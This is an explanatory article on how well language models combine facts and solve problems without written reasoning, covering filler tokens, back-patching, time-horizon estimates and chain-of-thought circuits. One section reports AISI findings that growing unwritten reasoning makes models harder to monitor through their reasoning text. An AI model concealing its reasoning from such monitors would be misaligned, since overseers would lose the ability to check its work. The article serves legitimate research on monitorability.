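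Greenblatt chose question types for which always giving the most common answer would be correct less than 5 percent of the time, and avoided phrases such as "17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7 percent of the single facts right, and 96.8 percent of the combined questions when it could reason first, so missing knowledge explains few failures, at least for that model.

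Greenblatt ran the questions without written steps, both with and without filler tokens:

| Model | Two hops, no filler (%) | Two hops, filler (%) | Three hops, no filler (%) | Three hops, filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4, released in 2023, correctly answered 9.7 percent of the two-hop questions and 3.9 percent of the three-hop ones. All models were at or near chance on four-hop questions. Progress was uneven, since Claude Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5.

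Gemini's scores are less certain than Claude's because testers cannot turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. Greenblatt included 20 solved examples to discourage it, but the service that relayed the replies might have left out some of the reasoning. Greenblatt estimated a slightly under 10 percent chance that this had greatly inflated the scores. Gemini scored close to chance on four-hop questions, where hidden reasoning would probably have helped too. Greenblatt also capped replies at 20 tokens, and raising the cap made little difference.

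Filler tokens add no layers, so the gains from them suggest that Gemini often had enough layers for a two-hop question but did not use them reliably. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. Accuracy also depended on how familiar the facts were. On a subset with better-known facts, Opus 4's accuracy with filler rose from 31 to 52 percent, though Gemini's fell from 60 to 53 percent.

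Another of Greenblatt's experiments separates the cost of retrieving several facts from the cost of retrieving them in sequence. Adding the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died takes two lookups, but a model can do both at once and then compute 92 + 76 = 168. Naming the element whose atomic number is the sum of two such facts requires another lookup that has to wait for the sum:

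| Task | Gemini 3 Pro (%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts | 89.0 | 85.7 |
| Name the element with that number | 36.0 | 7.3 |

The two sets of questions differ slightly because the second excludes atomic numbers from the facts to be added. Gemini also had filler tokens here, while Opus had five copies of the question. Even so, both models lost most of their accuracy when they had to use the sum for another lookup.

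Leo Gao, an AI researcher, predicted in January 2023 that models would continue to struggle with such questions. Gao's easier test was the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, which Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 got right in all 128 attempts. The harder test was to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). Gemini succeeded 80 percent of the time with filler and 20 percent without, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time.

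### When the facts are in the prompt

Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, such as a list of every Nobel laureate by year, so each hop only required finding a matching entry. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered all two- and three-hop questions correctly and over 75 percent of the four-hop ones.

*ImplicitHop* (2026) found a similar contrast in open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, tested with reasoning off. When the models had to recall the facts, they answered 37 to 64 percent of two-hop questions and at most 12 percent of those with four or more hops, although they had learned every fact. When the prompt instead stated the facts under invented names, along with 16 decoy chains, accuracy was at least 94 percent up to three hops, but by six hops it had dropped to 29 percent for Kimi and to chance for the other two. With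 real names in the prompt, so that the models could also use what they had learned, accuracy at six hops was 36 to 71 percent.

Attention can read a fact in the prompt at many layers, whereas a fact stored in the parameters may be accessible only in certain layers. This probably explains much of the difference. Having facts in the prompt does not always make them easy to combine, though. On synthetic graphs, the same three models could almost always name a direct neighbour of a starting point, but they named a point two links away only 9 to 40 percent of the time.

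Smaller models can fail even on very short prompts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch, nearly all on a trillion tokens of text. The two-hop test gives the model the birth years of three people, along with three statements that each match another person to one of them as born in the same year. The model then has to complete a sentence with the birth year of someone in the second group. The prompt contains all the facts needed, so the test measures how well the model combines facts, not how well it recalls them.

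Guessing among the three years scores 33 percent, and almost all the models stayed within 5 points of that. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50 percent, and most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu spread 500 tokens of unrelated text between the statements. The same models were nearly perfect when the prompt stated the year directly.

These low scores are consistent with the high ones for Opus 4.5 and Kimi, because Allen-Zhu tested relatively small models straight after pretraining and without solved examples in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B, the same size as the largest of them, was trained on about 15 times as much text. Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may well learn the skill. The study shows that the skill develops late in ordinary pretraining, well after models learn to look up a stated fact.

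### Hopping too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the two hops inside six open models with 32 to 80 layers. In the unfinished sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They excluded questions that a model could answer without the song title or without the word "performer". They then examined the residual stream at the end of "Imagine" and at the final word, "is".

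They read these vectors with a method called Patchscopes. They copied a vector into a second prompt, which listed names with short descriptions and ended in a placeholder, and let the model continue. If the model began to describe John Lennon, they counted the vector as containing Lennon. Unlike the logit lens, Patchscopes can detect an entity in early layers, before it ranks high among the output tokens.

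Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity at the end of "Imagine" in 41 to 78 percent of cases. In the five smaller models, it first appeared around layers 5 to 12 on average, and the answer appeared at the final word around layers 13 to 18. In between, mostly in the middle layers, they detected information moving from the end of "Imagine" to the final word. They concluded that the model finds Lennon early and looks up his spouse later, when the remaining layers may no longer contain the fact it needs.

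To test this, they introduced back-patching:

1. Run the question and save the vector at one position in a later layer.
2. Run the same question again, and insert the saved vector at the same position in an earlier layer.
3. Let the model continue from there.

The vector passes through some layers twice, so a bridge entity that the model found late gets another chance to reach the layers that store the second fact. Biran and colleagues applied this to questions where a model knew both facts but had failed to combine them:

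| Model | Layers | Failures corrected, patch at "Imagine" (%) | Failures corrected, patch at "is" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 57.3 | 57.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 66.3 | 56.4 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 63.2 | 61.8 |

These figures are upper limits, because Biran and colleagues counted a failure as corrected if any combination of source and target layers gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such combinations. With that many, some patches might produce the right answer by chance, and patching in unrelated vectors would show how often. Biran and colleagues also say the method is not a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

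Other evidence that the bridge entity appears later when models fail is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, it appeared three layers later on questions the model got wrong than on questions it got right, but in Llama 2 7B the difference was only 0.2 layers. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier on failed questions.

The order of the layers does not appear to be the whole problem. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on their invented facts so that it stored the first fact of each chain in earlier layers than the second, but its performance on two-hop questions stayed close to chance. They also rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in its activations. It learned to do so for the training questions but not for new ones.

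One suspected cause of these failures is a mismatch between two uses of the same entity. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when asked about Russ, and to read "Hay" as an input when asked where Hay was born. If the vectors for these two uses differ, the model could identify Hay but still be unable to look up Hay's birthplace. Back-patching suggests that the mismatch is not always an obstacle, since a vector from a late layer can sometimes work in an early one.

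### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known example of a traced two-hop answer comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept, and estimated how strongly the features influenced one another. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

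The answer therefore depended on the bridge entity. But the model also had a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", which Balesni and colleagues cite as a shortcut that coexists with real two-hop reasoning. A direct link is unsurprising because texts about Texas often mention the two cities together.

### The case for direct recall

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, doubt that models generally work through the hops in order. They used Patchscopes on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with questions of two to four hops that the models answered correctly. A model that resolves one hop after another should find the first bridge entity in an earlier layer than the answer. For Llama 3 8B, they measured the average layer in which each first became readable, and how often the answer came first:

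| Hops | First bridge entity, read at the subject (layer) | Answer, read at the last token (layer) | Answer readable first (% of questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70 |

Liu and colleagues use the term "layer-order inversion" for cases where the answer becomes readable at an earlier layer than the bridge entity. On average across two-hop questions, the bridge entity becomes readable first, as expected, but the order was reversed in 37 percent of individual questions.

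Their alternative explanation has two stages. In the early layers, the MLPs recall many facts associated with the words read so far, and these may already include the final answer. Deeper attention layers then extract the answer from this material. The probability of an answer is a sum over the routes that could lead to it:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(route | question) × P(answer | route, question)

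A model can answer hop by hop or go directly from the question to the answer. The sequence that Biran and colleagues observed would then be only the most common route. The model can fail because its early layers recall too little about the later facts or because attention does not pick out the answer.

Back-patching inserts a vector from a deeper layer into an early layer. Biran and colleagues think that this gives the model a second chance to look up the next fact. According to Liu and colleagues, it instead makes up for weak early recall and raises the probability of the right answer. They explain the benefit of written steps similarly, saying that writing down a bridge entity adds context that makes the answer easier to recall.

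The evidence for inversion is weaker than the table suggests. Patchscopes produces noisy text from early layers, often naming common countries or cities that may match the answer by chance. When Liu and colleagues filtered out most of the implausible outputs, the answer's lead on four-hop questions shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.8 with one filter and 0.2 with another. In GPT-J, the answer appeared later on average, around layer 9, compared with layer 5 for the first bridge entity. They also chose questions by checking that the model could recall each fact separately, which does not rule out shortcuts. An early answer may therefore show that a question was guessable rather than how models combine facts when they have to.

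### Telling the two accounts apart

Under both accounts, back-patching should help and the bridge entity can appear first in most two-hop questions. Changing the bridge entity is a better way to distinguish them. If the model uses Texas to find the capital, replacing Texas with California should change the answer to Sacramento, as it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the model goes straight from Dallas to Austin, the replacement should have little effect.

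Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is an invented person, so Llama 3 8B was never trained on text with her name near Martin Odersky's and could not have recalled the answer from her name alone. Its 20 percent accuracy, well above chance, is hard to explain unless it used the intermediate fact about Scala.

Some back-patching experiments could also help test the hop-by-hop account. A late-layer vector from the full question about Lennon's spouse may already contain Yoko Ono. If so, inserting it at an earlier layer would supply the answer. A vector from the shorter question about who performed "Imagine" should contain Lennon without singling out Ono. Liu and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which vectors from single-hop questions also improved two-hop answers, which fits the hop-by-hop account somewhat better.

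Other findings favour direct recall. Liu and colleagues cite work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers removed the models' knowledge of the first fact. In their own experiment, they added noise to the subject of a question, saved the resulting activations and inserted them one at a time into a normal run. In GPT-J, inserting them in the early layers at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than inserting them at the subject did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, inserting them in the early layers at the last few tokens had a much weaker effect than inserting them at the subject.

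Models probably both combine facts and recall answers directly, with direct recall playing a larger part in weaker models, on longer chains and for facts that often appear together. Most of the evidence from models' internals comes from models that combine facts poorly, so tests on the strongest models of 2026 would be more informative.

### Training data and layers for each extra hop

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured what it takes to learn longer chains. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on 500 invented people connected by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". The training data contained every single fact, plus a sample of multi-hop questions with answers but no written steps. The test used combinations that the models had not seen:

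| Multi-hop questions in training | Two hops (%) | Three hops (%) | Four hops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 99.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | – | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| 200,000 | – | 94.6 | 3.7 |
| 400,000 | – | 100 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | – | – | 6.3 |
| 2,000,000 | – | – | 100 |

Models needed about 10 times as much training data to learn three-hop questions as two-hop ones, and about 100 times as much to learn four-hop questions. With half as many people and relations, the factors were 5 and 20. Accuracy rose abruptly as the training data increased. A model trained on a million four-hop questions was nearly always wrong, while one trained on two million was always right.

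The main cause is the number of possible combinations of relations. With 20 relations, there are 400 possible two-hop sequences, 8,000 three-hop sequences and 160,000 four-hop sequences. When Yao and colleagues used the same first relation and the same second relation in every four-hop question, the model learned the task from the smallest training set. The variety of chains was therefore a much bigger problem than their length.

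Activation patching showed that a four-hop model found the entities in order. Changing the first entity had the largest effect in the first layer, changing the second had an effect mainly in the second and third layers, and changing the later ones had an effect in deeper layers. This is the clearest case of hop-by-hop recall, but the model was trained only for this task.

Yao and colleagues also proved that the number of layers L has to grow with the number of hops k, at least for some sets of relations:

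L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits per value, d is the width of the residual stream and H is the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that the person named in the question does not affect where the model attends. In a question such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?", the relations come before the person's name. The model could combine the relations before reaching the name, but the result would have to cover every possible person, and a vector's limited width restricts how much of that information it can hold.

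This bound is very weak for realistic model sizes. With 16-bit numbers, 768 values per vector and 12 heads, as in the smallest GPT-2, it requires a second layer only for chains of more than about 1.2 million hops. The patching experiment provides the evidence that each extra hop uses additional layers in practice, but it does not establish a fixed number of layers per hop for large language models.

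Training on easier questions first can reduce the amount of data needed. Yao and colleagues trained the model on two-hop questions, then added three-hop questions and finally four-hop ones. With this order, four-hop questions required 5 times as much data as two-hop questions, down from 100 times, and three-hop questions required 2 times as much, down from 10. Mixing in the easier questions from the start helped only modestly. Allen-Zhu similarly recommends including simple two-hop examples in language model pretraining well before the first trillion tokens.

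## How much models now do without written steps

Most of the failures described so far come from small models or models released before 2026, so they are weak evidence about the best current models. Tests from late 2026 show that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing out steps, many problems that take people several minutes or more.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers often have one model review another's reasoning text, so the institute tracks how much a model can do without such text. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening, some faster than they expected.

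Without written working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested before it, the figure was at most about 6 minutes. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, notes that both figures are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the model ran.

AISI had already noticed the change when OpenAI released Astra in September. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that Astra could solve "significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning", according to the technology news site The Stack.

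### Measuring difficulty in human time

A raw score depends on how hard the test is, so 80 percent on school exercises shows much less ability than 80 percent on olympiad problems. To compare results across tests, researchers estimate how long a skilled person would need for each task. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which its success rate falls to a chosen level, usually 50 percent.

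*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* fits a curve to the results, after correcting for lucky guesses and giving each benchmark equal weight. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

Here p is the success rate on tasks that take a person time t, h is the 50 percent horizon, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In the testers' main fit for Astra, h is 18.7 minutes and s is 0.554. This curve is shallow: predicted success reaches 80 percent only for tasks of 1.5 minutes or less, and is still about 34 percent for tasks that take an hour. A 19-minute horizon therefore doesn't mean that Astra reliably solves all shorter tasks.

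The estimate is also much less certain than a single number suggests. Astra scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and the suite has few tasks long enough to show where it starts to fail. The result depends heavily on how the testers dealt with this:

| Data used for the fit | Astra's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| The 31 benchmarks with single-token answers | 2.5 hours |
| The same, without benchmarks where Astra's success hardly varied | 9 minutes |
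| The 31 benchmarks plus ten imaginary ones of 2 to 96 hours, all scored 0 | 19 minutes |
| The same 41, plus six real benchmarks with longer answers | 25 minutes |

A commenter objected to the imaginary benchmarks because the curve fitted to the real data does not predict zeros on long tasks, and puts Astra above 50 percent on two-hour tasks. The testers replied that a curve fitted to nearly perfect scores is weak evidence, and that Astra does badly on some puzzles that people finish quickly. Those are good reasons to distrust the 2.5-hour figure, but they don't establish what should replace it. If the imaginary benchmarks start at four hours, using three of them instead of ten raises the median estimate from 24 to 43 minutes.

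The testers themselves judge that the horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. For competition mathematics alone, they estimate 24 minutes, with a range of 17 to 41. This is reasonably close to AISI's estimate for mathematics at that time, which was 30 minutes.

The same method gave GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, a horizon of 3 minutes, with a range from under 1 minute to 62. This range overlaps Astra's, but the benchmark scores show a clear improvement. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and the average gain across all 37 was 19.5 points. *Think Fast*, the earlier paper that introduced the tasks, used data up to April 2026 to make a median forecast that horizons would pass 7 minutes in 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra probably passed 7 minutes within five months, and may have passed 30.

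### Perplexity and unwritten computation

Models have become better at answering without written steps as pretraining has made them better at predicting text. Researchers measure prediction with perplexity. If pᵢ is the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came at position i in a text of N tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Lower values are better. Perplexities of different models are comparable only when measured on the same text, and they need adjusting if the models split that text into different tokens.

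In its November 2026 study, OpenAI found that lower perplexity in the base model and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. It linked reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text to a different ability, control over what appears in the chain of thought. A model with more control can leave a step out of its text when told to, but that alone would not let it solve harder problems in a single pass.

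The link with perplexity makes sense because a model in pretraining has to predict each token in one pass, and human writing skips many steps. If a textbook prints the solution directly after an equation, a model that hasn't memorised the page can predict the solution only by working it out internally. Models learn many easier patterns, such as grammar and common phrases, early in training, so further reductions in perplexity must come partly from predicting passages that skip steps.

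In December 2026, draganover collected more evidence for the relation and found that no-CoT ability correlates strongly with base-model perplexity. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of draganover's post, gives some of the figures. The evidence includes 25 open-weight models, and perplexities estimated on one alignment team's internal code, documents and Slack messages, which models are unlikely to have memorised because they are private. In the post, draganover estimates that an internal OpenAI model can do tasks of about 25 minutes (range 15 to 50) without visible reasoning, and expects hour-long tasks by 2027 if the trend continues.

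Astra does better than its perplexity would predict. OpenAI included Astra when it fitted its trend line, which pulls the line towards Astra and makes the model look typical. According to Barlark, draganover refitted the line without Astra. Astra then lay about 6.6 standard deviations above the line on one benchmark, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra lay about 8 above it on another. Gaps that large are unlikely to be chance, but they don't measure how many more problems the models solved.

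Something besides perplexity must therefore have contributed. The looped design that the press has attributed to Astra is an obvious candidate, but OpenAI may also have changed the training data or methods. As Barlark summarises the post, stopping the growth of unwritten reasoning would probably require halting improvements in perplexity, but that might not be enough.

### Filler tokens and repeated problems

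Some models do better still when the prompt contains extra tokens. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a set of fairly easy competition problems to answer without written steps. It solved 45 percent of them, and 51 percent when the prompt also included a count such as "1 2 3". A difference this large would arise by chance about four times in ten million. Repeating the problem several times helped about as much.

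Repeating the problem gave no larger a gain than plain counting, so most of the gain probably came from the extra positions. Any advantage of repetition over filler was apparently small, even though every token in a second copy can draw on the entire problem. In the first copy, tokens can attend only backwards, so the network processes the start of the problem without any information about the end.

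An earlier Redwood Research experiment, *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, had older models produce irrelevant text such as "a b c d e" before solving a problem, and found no gain for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. A reader of Redwood Research's blog later tried filler on DeepSeek V3 and found no statistically significant gain, but had not checked whether the model already knew the test problems.

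Astra benefits more than Opus 4.5 did. The table gives its accuracy without filler, then the change in percentage points as the testers added a longer and longer count to the prompt:

| Filler tokens | Competition mathematics | Hash | Strategic questions with numerical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 20.4% | 92.5% |
| 10 | +2.1 | +1.1 | −14.2 |
| 50 | +6.5 | +2.2 | −12.3 |
| 100 | +9.5 | +3.9 | −10.4 |
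| 500 | +12.4 | +3.7 | −3.8 |
| 1,000 | +11.6 | +4.5 | −7.5 |

With 500 filler tokens, Astra solved more than half of the mathematics problems it had otherwise missed. It improved much less on Hash, which the testers class as a serial reasoning task. This fits the view that filler mainly helps with parallel work, but two tasks are too few to establish this.

A simpler explanation is that filler changes how the model interprets the prompt, perhaps as a sign that accuracy matters. The mathematics results fit extra computation better, because the gain grew with the number of tokens and then levelled off. The 14-point drop on the strategic questions looks more like a reaction to the prompt, because ten additional positions should not reduce the model's capacity to compute. The testers also added a sentence about the filler to the system prompt, which may have caused the drop.

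### Hard mathematics and easy puzzles

Astra's performance is very uneven. The testers also estimated a horizon for each benchmark separately:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) | Astra's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 | 24 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual patterns) | 1 | 55 | 5.7 minutes |
| Hash | 4 | 20 | 1.5 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 | 1.5 minutes |
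| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 | 1.2 minutes |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 | 28 seconds |
| KenKen | 3 | 15 | 15 seconds |

KenKen is a number puzzle like sudoku in which groups of cells must also produce given results, such as a sum of 7. Astra's horizon for KenKen is about a hundredth of its horizon for competition mathematics.

One reason is that human time includes the search for an approach. A student may spend most of 40 minutes on ideas that fail, and then need only a few lines to finish. A model trained on a huge number of solved problems may recognise the right method immediately, which leaves a fairly short calculation. But recognising that a puzzle is a KenKen saves almost no work, because the numbers are new each time and each cell restricts the others.

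The time a task takes a person also reflects total effort, whereas a forward pass is limited in how many steps it can do in sequence. Adding fifty separate pairs of numbers would take a person several minutes, but a network can do all the additions at the same time. A puzzle that takes a person thirty seconds may involve a longer chain of deductions, each depending on the one before. And some tasks, such as counting letters, are quick for people mainly because they can see the letters.

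Horizons are also hard to compare across benchmarks because a high score can still give a short horizon if people do the tasks quickly. Astra solved 78 percent of the chess puzzles and only 20 percent of the Hash tasks, yet its horizon is slightly shorter for chess, apparently because the chess puzzles were quick for people.

These results show that models can do some multi-step work in one pass. GPT-5.5 and Astra solved every arithmetic problem in the suite, and Astra also answered every question that required up to ten chained lookups. None of the 37 benchmarks tests letter counting, and a model that scores well in mathematics may still fail at it. Astra's low score on KenKen may be due to little training on such grids rather than too few layers.

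### How test conditions bias the scores

Tests can understate what models can do without written steps, for example when testers cannot switch off a model's reasoning. According to Barlark, draganover's analysis marked as wrong any sample in which a Claude model reasoned, even if the model could have answered correctly without reasoning. The analysis excluded Claude models that reasoned on more than 10 percent of samples, so this rule lowered the remaining models' scores by at most 10 percentage points.

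Unfamiliar prompts can hurt performance more. A reasoning model may have had little training on questions it must answer immediately. Qwen3.5-397B's score on 4-digit multiplication, for example, fell to zero when the prompt had no solved examples. A low score without such examples may reflect confusion about the format more than an inability to compute.

The prompt also complicates the comparison between Astra and GPT-5.5, because the testers used the "immediate-recall" system prompt for Astra but did not rerun GPT-5.5 with it. They also took one answer per question from Astra and eight from GPT-5.5. They doubt that either difference matters much. A better prompt for GPT-5.5 might have narrowed the gap somewhat, but the prompt is unlikely to explain a rise from 1 to 55 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

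Hidden reasoning also inflates scores, although the interface reported no reasoning tokens in any of the roughly 71,000 samples from Astra's filler experiments. Recall of published competition problems inflates them too. Researchers who try several amounts of filler and report only the best score will tend to overstate the gain, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck.

Longer answers also raise scores, because the model writes them over many forward passes. Astra solved 79 percent of programming problems from the competition site Codeforces without a chain of thought, but it could use each line of a program when it wrote the next.

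## What a written step changes inside the model

A chain of thought helps a model the same way the finished lines of a program helped Astra. Any result the model writes down can pass through all the layers again, though the network and its parameters stay the same.

### From the last layer back to the first

Suppose a model with 32 layers has to name the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death, and writes "Tesla died at 86. Element 86 is radon." If each word and number is one token, four of the passes do most of the work:

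| Text so far | Next token | Main work in this pass |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Tesla | Choosing which fact to look up first, and copying the name |
| … Tesla died at | 86 | Recalling Tesla's age at death |
| … Tesla died at 86. Element | 86 | Copying the number |
| … Element 86 is | radon | Recalling the element |

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the model finds the age only at layer 28, too late for layers 10 to 15 to look up the element. When it writes "86", the token's learned vector enters at the first layer in the next pass, so the number is available to layers 10 to 15.

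Later passes can attend to activations at earlier positions as well as the tokens there. But attention in a given layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. In a 32-layer model, a result that first appears at layer 28 is therefore available only to layers 29 to 32 at later positions. In a standard transformer, the last layer's output can reach the first layer only through the written token.

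Writing out a result also puts it in a form the early layers can use, which avoids the suspected mismatch between the vectors that represent an entity as output and those that represent it as input.

Writing a step also commits the model to one value. Whether the model gave "86" a probability of 60 or 99 percent, the same token vector enters the next pass. This removes small inaccuracies, but it can also turn uncertainty into a mistake. If the software picks "87", the model will probably go on to name francium.

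Training data may be another reason why intermediate steps help. *Why think step by step?* (2023) proposes that they are useful when the data has a local structure, with related things mentioned together in overlapping groups. For example, biographies give Tesla's age at death as 86 and chemistry books list radon as element 86, but hardly any text links Tesla to radon. Writing down the age first lets a model answer two familiar questions instead of one unfamiliar one. This could explain why written steps help even on tasks that need few layers.

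A model still has to compute each step within the forward passes that write it, and the small models in Kasliwal's experiment could not do the long sums.

### Errors over many steps

More steps also mean more chances to make a mistake. If each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the answer, the probability that all n steps are correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

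| Number of steps | e = 5% | e = 1% | e = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 36.6% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 36.8% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln s / ln(1 − e)

If errors are independent, a model with a 1 percent error rate per step has a 50 percent chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. With a 0.1 percent error rate, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. Improving accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent barely shows on a one-step test, but it lets the model complete about ten times as many steps at the same success rate.

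Real models do not make errors independently. Sinha and colleagues gave Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, had to add its number to a running total, and wrote only the new total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, however, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5 percent per turn to produce that result, far above the rate on the first turn.

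To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text was part of the problem. Accuracy fell further as the researchers put more wrong answers into the history. They suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly tends to follow a history full of errors with more errors. Larger models were no less affected by earlier errors.

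Reasoning models did not show the effect. They can also check a result and go back, which breaks the independence assumption in a way that raises the success rate. If a model catches and repairs a share c of its errors, its error rate per step falls from e to roughly e(1 − c). In a 100-step solution with a 1 percent error rate per step, repairing nine out of ten errors would raise the success rate from 37 to about 90 percent.

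A check works only if it does not repeat the original mistake. A model that recalls the wrong age for Tesla will probably recall the same wrong age when it checks. In arithmetic, a model can check its answer by a different method. A whole number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. Both 4,387 and 2,956 leave 4, so their product must leave the same remainder as 4 × 4 = 16, which leaves 7. The correct product, 12,967,972, passes this test. The plausible wrong answer 12,894,572 leaves 2 and fails.

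In 2025, writing out steps already made a very large difference on the running-total task when models received many words in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not handle even four additions without written steps, while its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432, and GPT-5 reached more than 2,100.

### Circuits inside a chain of thought

Researchers can study each pass in a chain of thought with the same tools they use on an immediate answer. The clearest results come from small networks. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on tasks that require updating a state for each item in a list. In the parity task, the list contains zeros and ones, and the state records whether the number of ones so far is even (0) or odd (1). The model had to write the state after each item.

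For the list 1, 0, 1, 1, the correct states are 1, 1, 0, 1. The list takes up positions 1 to 4 and an end marker sits at position 5. Suppose the model has written the first two states, at positions 6 and 7. It finds the next one as follows:

1. The attention head in the first layer finds the end marker and retrieves its position, 5.
2. The first MLP uses this and the current position, 7, to work out which item comes next: 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.
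3. The attention head in the second layer retrieves item 3, which is a 1.
4. The previous state, also a 1, is already in the residual stream because it is the token the model has just written. The second MLP combines the two and produces the new state, 0.

Cabannes and colleagues call this mechanism an iteration head. Accuracy stayed perfect when they blocked all attention except these two routes, but dropped almost to chance when they blocked either one.

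The two attention heads only fetch the next item, regardless of what the model does with it. To show this, the researchers trained a model to copy a list, then retrained only its second MLP on parity. It reached 100 percent accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data. A model trained on another step-by-step task first also learned parity faster, needing under 300 passes in total instead of about 1,000.

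However, some networks with narrower residual streams learned other attention patterns instead of an iteration head. For parity, a model can also add up all the ones at once, and some small models did better when they answered directly than when they wrote out the states.

Large language models are less tidy internally. *How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama 2 7B on puzzles about invented creatures, so that the model had to work from the text rather than from remembered facts. A typical puzzle states that tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and asks whether Max is bright. After six worked examples, the model writes that Max is a lempus, lempuses are tumpuses, Max is a tumpus, tumpuses are bright, and therefore Max is bright.

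Dutta and colleagues divided this chain into ten subtasks of three types: deciding what to write about next, copying a statement, and drawing a conclusion from two statements. The same attention heads contributed most to all three types, although the researchers had expected different heads for each. With only about 400 of its 1,024 heads active and the others fixed at their average output, the model kept more than 90 percent of its accuracy.

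The heads did play different roles at different depths. Those in the first half of the network moved information between related words, such as from "lempus" to "tumpus". The heads that wrote the answer to each subtask were all in layer 16 or later, out of 32 layers.

Several of these heads worked in parallel, some drawing on the question, some on the steps the model had just written and some on the worked examples. The heads that used the model's own steps were most important when it reached a conclusion. But every fact in these puzzles is already in the question, so the model needs its own text less than in the Tesla example, where 86 doesn't appear until the model writes it.

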